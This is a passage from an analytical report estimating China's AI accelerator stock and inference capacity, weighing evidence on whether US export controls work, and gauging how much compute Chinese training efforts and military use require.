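| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 150–290 | 45–95 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 550–820 | 360–530 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 270–410 | 160–250 |
| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 H100e | 460–910 | 95–185 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 650–910 | 295–410 |
| *Total* | | | about 1,500–2,000 |

The H800's lower figure comes from DeepSeek's live service and its upper figure from DeepSeek's tests. The 910C's range is 60% to 90% of an H100's output. The other figures are rougher:

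- A 910B counts as half a 910C, because it has one die instead of two.
- An A100 counts as 16% to 32% of an H100. The lower figure is its share of an H800's output on V4-Flash, and the upper figure is its share of the H100's arithmetic rate.
- For the other Chinese chips, each H100e produces between half as much as an H100 and the same amount.
- For smuggled chips, each H100e produces between what an H800 did in live service and what an H100 did in tests.

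The legally bought Nvidia chips provide about a third of the tokens but only a quarter of the H100e, mainly because the H20 does better on R1 than expected from its arithmetic rate. Companies that want to train models will probably reserve their H800s and smuggled chips for that. If they used all of these chips for training, inference capacity would fall by about a quarter.

Subtracting about 5% for failed chips leaves 1.4 to 1.9 billion output tokens per second. Uncertainty about the number of chips widens this to roughly 1.2 to 2.5 billion. Both ranges assume that every working chip is installed and busy. If chips are instead busy 20% to 55% of the time, average output would be about 0.3 to 1.1 billion tokens per second.

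If the chips added in 2026 produce as many tokens per H100e as the older ones, full capacity at the end of the year would be about 2 to 4 billion tokens per second with the same model.

### Estimating the stock from demand

A second ChinaTalk study made a demand-side estimate, starting from the work that China's chips do, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The two results were compared only after both studies were finished. But their agreement is weak evidence, because the demand-side estimate depends mostly on one uncertain assumption.

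The study estimates that China's inference work would keep 237,000 H100s running continuously. Services for businesses account for about 50,000 of these, assuming Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones. Recommendation systems account for 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses for another 45,000. ChinaTalk is least confident in the last figure.

ChinaTalk estimated the compute needed for training separately. It started from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3, raised that figure by half for suspected underreporting, and then estimated how many models other Chinese developers train. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours a year, which requires 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation.

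ChinaTalk then makes two allowances for idle chips:

chips used for inference = 237,000 ÷ 55% = 431,000 H100e

total stock = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e

The 55% is the share of deployed inference chips that are processing requests at a given moment. ChinaTalk considers 40% to 70% plausible. The 20% is meant to be the share of all the chips China has bought, including those in transit or in clusters still starting up, that are in use at a given moment. ChinaTalk based the 20% on conversations with experts and on the range others have proposed, 10% to 30%.

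This method appears to count some idle time twice. The 559,000 H100e already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. On average, only 237,000 H100e are in use for inference and about 34,000 for training at any moment. The table shows the result of dividing each figure by the share of chips in use.

| Share of all chips in use | ChinaTalk's method | Counting idle time once |
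|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

With idle time counted once, the demand study matches the supply count only if about 10% of chips are in use.

The workload estimates are uncertain too. For business customers, ChinaTalk assumes that an H100e handles 0.8 million tokens per hour, or about 220 per second. On the requests in the calculation above, an H100 running R1 generates about 910 tokens per second and processes about 3,600 input tokens per second. At that speed, the same work would need about a quarter as many chips if the business figures count only output, or about a twentieth if they also include input. But OpenAI's models, on which ChinaTalk bases its business estimate, may be slower to run than R1.

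ChinaTalk's estimate for casual users implies a much faster rate. It estimates that 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day each would need only about 1,000 H100e, which works out to 12.5 million tokens per hour for each H100e. At the rate ChinaTalk used for businesses, the same people would need nearly 16,000 H100e.

World token traffic also suggests that much of China's stock was idle or doing other work. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input tokens. At full load, the chips in China could process about 8 billion per second running R1. But traffic figures leave out training and recommendation systems, and many services use models that need more computation than R1.

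Utilisation may have changed a great deal in 2026. ChinaTalk calculated that if inference demand grew fivefold during the year and utilisation stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e. It has about 4 million, including rented chips, so by ChinaTalk's method utilisation would have to rise to about 57% to meet that demand. The higher rents and closed subscriptions of 2026 are consistent with some rise in utilisation, although more efficient models could have absorbed part of the demand.

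### Comparing with China's official total

The official total for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. That falls between ChinaTalk's in-country count without smuggled chips (1.4 million) and with them (1.8 million). The official figure for June 2026 is equivalent to 2.2 million H100s, compared with about 2.4 million in the projection above for mid-2026.

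This is better evidence than the demand study because officials count data centres instead of chip sales. But the comparison is partly circular, because the main reason to think the totals refer to 16-bit arithmetic is that they then match the supply count. If they referred to 8-bit arithmetic, the total for the end of 2025 would be only 0.8 million H100e. That would be hard to reconcile with the roughly 1.4 million that Chinese companies bought legally or made, unless more than 40% of those chips were not yet in a data centre that officials had counted.

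The official total therefore supports an estimate of one to two million H100e in the country, but it isn't enough to determine how many chips smugglers brought in.

### Comparing with China's share of world computing power

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Out of a world total of about 20 million H100e, that is a little over 1 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the same total.

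ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8%, if it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers, as Epoch AI did. But ChinaTalk took the remaining counts largely from Epoch AI's data, so the agreement between the two estimates mostly confirms that ChinaTalk added them up correctly.

Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data at the end of April 2026, so the 5% figure is out of date. Adding its median estimate for these chips, 660,000 H100e, to the 1.16 million raises the share to about 9%.

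Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 is about 2 million, close to the in-country count. The check isn't fully independent, because the figure for chips made in China comes from production estimates rather than customs records.

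### Which inputs matter most

How people use the chips affects the estimate more than how many chips there are. The last column of the next table shows the ratio between the results at the two ends of each range.

| Input | Range | Result affected | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | 8,000–128,000 tokens | Tokens per second | 40 |
| Serving software | Two programs on the same hardware | Tokens per second | 4.8 |
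| Share of time chips are busy | 20–55% | Average tokens per second | 2.8 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000–1.3 million H100e | Chips in China | 1.7 |
| Rented chips | 600,000–1.8 million H100e | All chips available | 1.5 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 560,000–1.1 million H100e | Chips in China | 1.4 |
| Output per chip | Ranges in the R1 table | Tokens per second | 1.4 |
| Legal foreign chips | 395,000–570,000 H100e | Chips in China | 1.1 |

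The estimate of the effect of input length comes from Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6 on Blackwell chips. The effect would be smaller for a model with a compact KV cache, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The software figure comes from SemiAnalysis tests cited by Epoch AI. At about 35 tokens per second per user, a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Large companies would notice such a gap and switch programs, so the gap matters more for small owners.

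The count of legally bought chips has the best evidence and contributes the least uncertainty. Finding another 100,000 A100s would add about 30,000 H100e, less than 2% of the stock in China. Reliable data on how busy Chinese servers are or how long their requests are would improve the estimate far more than a more exact count of these chips.

### A shrinking share of the world's chips

The Nvidia chips China bought before each restriction made up about 2.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026 their share will be below 1%, even if none has failed.

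| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World total | about 20 million H100e | at least 47 million H100e |
| Pre-restriction Nvidia chips | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| All chips in China | 9% | 6% |
| Including rented chips | 14% | 9% or less |

Most of the growth comes from Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's own chips doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching 2 million H100e. The 47 million includes Google's shipments from those two quarters and Huawei's output, but excludes Google's other two quarters and all chips from Amazon and AMD.

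The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world total grows at the same rate in 2027, the pre-restriction Nvidia chips will make up about 0.4% of it by the end of that year.

The old stock looks larger when measured by memory bandwidth, but its share still shrinks quickly. The old chips have the combined bandwidth of about 2.1 million H100s, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the chips Nvidia ships in 2026 alone have the bandwidth of roughly 21 million.

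## What the estimate says about training, export controls and military use

Some people argue that old chips help a country train new models even if nobody trains on them. If older and weaker chips can serve users, companies can keep their best chips for training.

Tencent made this argument to investors in May 2025, after the United States had restricted the H20. Its president, Martin Lau, was counting on the company's high-end chips for several more generations of models. Sun (2025) reports in *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training* that Lau planned to meet the growing demand for inference with smaller models, better software and other chips. Lau pointed out that doubling the efficiency of inference has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that many Chinese developers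 divided their hardware this way, running inference on Huawei's Ascends and saving their scarce Nvidia chips for training.

### What happened to the chips Tencent saved

Tencent gave its best chips first to advertising and content recommendation, which are largely inference, because they bring in money immediately. Training came second. A company that can move its chatbot to weaker hardware may still prefer to keep its most profitable services on good chips.

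By November 2026 Tencent had moved much of its inference to domestic chips. Its cloud business mainly ran inference, and its efficient models needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Yet on the same call Lau said that the new US rule on rented chips would probably slow the company's next model. Serving users on domestic chips had protected Tencent's cloud revenue but had not given it enough chips for training. Once a company has moved its users to domestic hardware, buying more of it doesn't free any more good chips for training.

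China as a whole seems to have plenty of chips to reserve for training. Its legally bought H800s and its smuggled chips come to about 570,000 H100e, more than four times what ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers needed for training. But the chips have many owners, who may not want to lend them to a competitor, and some are in clusters too small to train a large model. ChinaTalk also based its figure on DeepSeek-V3, which has less than a quarter of the roughly 3 trillion parameters in Z.ai's design for its next flagship, GLM-5.5.

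Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date. The delay is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because the US rule took effect only on 19 November. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The source also said the rule could push the release into 2027.

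Moonshot AI is a better test because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, so it has few good chips of its own to free up. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity available in China could not replace what Moonshot would lose if its overseas access ended entirely. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally arrive around January 2027, but the source expects it around mid-2027. A delay that long would support the view that domestic chips can't fill the gap, although defences against distillation have also slowed Moonshot.

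In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to affect post-training, which refines an existing model, and the loss of rented chips to affect pretraining, which builds a new one. If he is right, updates to existing models could continue while new flagships fall behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November and built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, fits that pattern.

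### Reinforcement learning uses inference chips for training

Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts uses decode, just as answering a user does, so chips that are poor at conventional training can do this part.

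DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of how much this helps. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 1,500 tokens per second per chip. In live service, an H800 generated 1,850 tokens per second. Generating a token takes nearly as much chip time as training on it, so an H800 that both generated and trained on each token would process only about 820 tokens per second.

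An H20 generates about 675 tokens per second with R1, which has the same design as V3. Just over two H20s could therefore generate enough text to keep one H800 training full-time, raising the H800's output by about 80%. This assumes the developer uses each generated token once. Long attempts would slow the H20s and increase the number needed.

The H20s don't need a fast connection to the training cluster. They occasionally have to receive updated parameters, but copying R1's 671 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second takes only about 13 seconds. Developers can also let the H20s keep working with slightly outdated parameters.

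Dividing a country's chips into a training stock and an inference stock can mislead about its capacity for both. Ten thousand H20s running R1 could generate a trillion tokens for reinforcement learning in under two days, but they couldn't serve users while doing so. Restricting chips with high memory bandwidth, as the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 did, also limits some kinds of training.

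### Horinger and the largest single cluster

Pretraining still needs a large group of closely connected chips, and a national total gives little indication of how large the biggest group is. According to Epoch AI's analysis, reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Huawei's 81,000-H100e data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, equal to roughly 40% of the capacity of all the AI chips in China.

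If both sites ran equally efficiently, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take 14 months at Horinger. China's total would be the same whether its chips were in one building or spread across dozens of sites like Horinger, but only the single building could train a model larger than Colossus 2 can.

Even Horinger may not work as one cluster. Its roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are in three buildings, spread across two separate zones of the campus. Epoch AI thinks the buildings opened in June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman noted that Huawei had never disclosed a training run on more than several thousand Ascends. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects 2027 to be the critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through long training jobs.

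A smaller site can still train very good models. In theory, Horinger could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about a day and a half. The gap matters most for developers trying to match the largest American runs, and it won't close soon. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and Huawei's sister site at Wuhu may reach about 151,000 a few months earlier.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked why China, with its cheap energy, can't put four or ten times as many chips together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that competing Chinese companies would have to pool their chips more than any American developer has. It also criticises a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, to cap China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. The chips in China make up about 6% of the world total,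 so they would reach the cap if the United States had 60%. But a cap on the total would not stop China from gathering its best chips in one place.

### Whether controls fail when inference runs on Chinese chips

McGuire says the controls aim to hold back China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. Critics have good evidence that Chinese companies run models well without the newest foreign chips. DeepSeek serves paying customers on Huawei's 950DT. According to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*, Tencent's managers said in November that domestic supply could fully support inference and that domestic chips were producing far more tokens than they had imagined a year earlier.

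More than 10 million people use Tencent's agent WorkBuddy, consuming over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. That is about 1.2 billion tokens per second. If China's chips processed every token with R1, without caching, WorkBuddy would occupy about a seventh of the stock the country had at the end of 2025.

With a newer model and good caching, WorkBuddy would need far fewer chips. If it ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash service on the 950DT, about 1,250 chips could process the new input and another 530 could write the replies. This assumes that 97% of the input is in the cache and that 0.3% of tokens are output, as in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded.

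| Daily users as heavy as WorkBuddy's | Tokens per second | 950DTs at full load | 950DTs if busy 20–55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.2 billion | 1,800 | 3,000–9,000 |
| 100 million | 12 billion | 18,000 | 32,000–89,000 |
| 1.4 billion (every WeChat user) | 160 billion | 250,000 | 450,000–1.2 million |

These assumptions are favourable. At the 56% cache rate of DeepSeek's 2025 fleet, the first row would need about 20,000 chips at full load instead of 1,800, and a larger model would need even more. Still, Tencent could plausibly serve its present users on a limited number of domestic chips.

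Critics also argue that the controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Nvidia has made this case for years, and a 2025 Hindustan Times opinion piece, *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, says Washington was "surrendering control to Beijing". Nvidia once had about 90% of China's AI chip market. Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025, and IDC's figures imply about 34% of units in the first half of 2026. Lau, whose company buys the chips, also expects the latest rule to speed up domestic development.

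The small gap between the two countries' models also supports the critics. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. The institute, which favours tighter controls, attributes much of China's success to distillation.

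Defenders of the controls reply that being able to run a model does not mean having enough chips to meet demand for it. According to the table, giving every WeChat user an agent used as heavily as WorkBuddy would take more 950DTs than Huawei will make in 2026, unless the chips ran nearly all the time. Demand is also rising quickly. WorkBuddy's revenue grew more than fivefold from the second quarter to the third, while Huawei's chip output will roughly double this year. Tencent's capital investment was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2025. Some of that was for training, but Tencent would be unlikely to spend so much if it needed only a few thousand more chips.

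Chinese chips have also replaced only part of the supply lost to the controls. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. The same share of Nvidia's expected 2026 shipments would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e. Chinese chipmakers will produce roughly a fifth of that this year, about 950,000 H100e. Nvidia's falling market share is partly a direct result of the ban, so it does not show that Chinese suppliers have replaced the lost chips.

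McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. He calculates that even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, down from 5% in 2025. His comparison uses arithmetic rates, which understate how useful Huawei's chips are for decode. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Huawei could therefore gain ground in decode while losing it in training and prefill.

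The experience of Chinese services is better evidence of whether China has enough chips for its own users than a comparison with Nvidia's output, because Nvidia also sells to the whole world. In 2025 shortages affected serving more than training, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. That November, Tencent said it was giving its own products priority over cloud customers and that its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. A year later Tencent no longer described inference as constrained, but Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, and rents for good chips were rising.

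Large Chinese companies with efficient models can serve their current users on the chips they have. But I would not say the export controls have failed, because China would almost certainly be running much more AI without them.

Better data could settle more of the dispute. If domestic supply is sufficient, Chinese providers should be able to lift usage limits and serve large models as fast as American providers do, and chip rents in China should fall towards those elsewhere. If there are too few chips, the number of tokens served will grow only about as fast as chip deliveries and efficiency gains allow, and providers will keep rationing their best models. It will take longer to learn whether export controls speed up China's shift to domestic chips enough to defeat their purpose. The best evidence will be how much HBM Chinese factories make in 2027 and 2028, and whether developers can train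 leading models entirely on Chinese chips.

### How many old servers a military would need

The Chinese military needs much less inference capacity than Tencent's public users, and a few old servers can handle a lot of office work. In August 2025, a People's Liberation Army unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents, among other tasks, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

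Suppose that each member of staff submits 100 documents in an eight-hour day, each with 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words), and gets a 1,000-token answer. For 10,000 staff, that is a million requests a day, or an average of 35 per second. Allowing for peaks three times as high, the servers must handle about 104 per second:

servers = staff × requests per day ÷ seconds in the working day × 3 ÷ requests per second per server

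By the earlier estimates, an eight-A100 server running DeepSeek-V4-Flash completes 5.6 of these requests per second. Ant Group's measurements imply about 1.5 per second for an eight-H20 server running the more demanding R1.

| Staff | A100 servers with V4-Flash | H20 servers with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 186 | 700 |
| 1 million | 1,860 | 7,000 |

The 19 servers for 10,000 staff contain 152 A100s, about 0.1% of the A100s that China bought legally and that probably still work. Even a million staff would need only about a tenth of those A100s, or 4% of the H20s. A twofold error in either server's speed would hardly matter. No plausible export rule could prevent this kind of use, because the chips are already in the country and Chinese-made ones can do the same work.

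### What the procurement records show

China's military has tried to get chips of this kind for years. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of these records name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

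These are counts of records, and a record may be for one chip or hundreds. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* says the records don't show whether restricted chips ever reached the military. In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology awarded 396 million yuan for a cluster of 474 servers. If each server had eight accelerators, the cluster would have about 3,800, a tiny part of the national stock.

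Many other requests were very small. Neowin reports in *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips* that the military issued notices for at least eight H20s, or one server, to run DeepSeek-R1. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s to run two smaller models. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), but not all of these buyers were military. Some units rent chips instead. The PLA's logistics force signed a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time with a commercial provider, so the chips could stay in an ordinary Chinese data centre.

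The military also uses Huawei's chips. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found 15 patent filings over two years by military-linked institutions that cited Ascend hardware and 35 that cited A100s. Reuters could not determine whether the Nvidia chips had arrived before the restrictions. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe a contractor, Shanxi 100 Trust, that builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and appears to earn tens of millions of yuan from defence contracts.

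Nvidia says that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses, and dismisses the purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The server calculation supports the first claim as far as office work is concerned. But even a small purchase can matter. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs*, said that one server with eight GPUs is enough to adapt an open Chinese model for developing autonomous weapons or for cyber operations.

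Running large numbers of agents differs from serving office staff, because the number of agents does not depend on the number of staff. If a cyber unit wanted to run 10,000 agents at once on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would need about 7,100 H200s or 174 GB300s at the rates Artificial Analysis measured. The 152 A100s that could serve 10,000 office staff would be of little use, since each of their servers is too small to hold the model. Both the quantity and the age of a military's chips therefore matter for this kind of work.

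The PLA also depends on the civilian industry for its models. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and argue that slowing these companies' training would slow the military too. Export controls may therefore affect the military more through the quality of the models it can get than through the number of servers it can buy.
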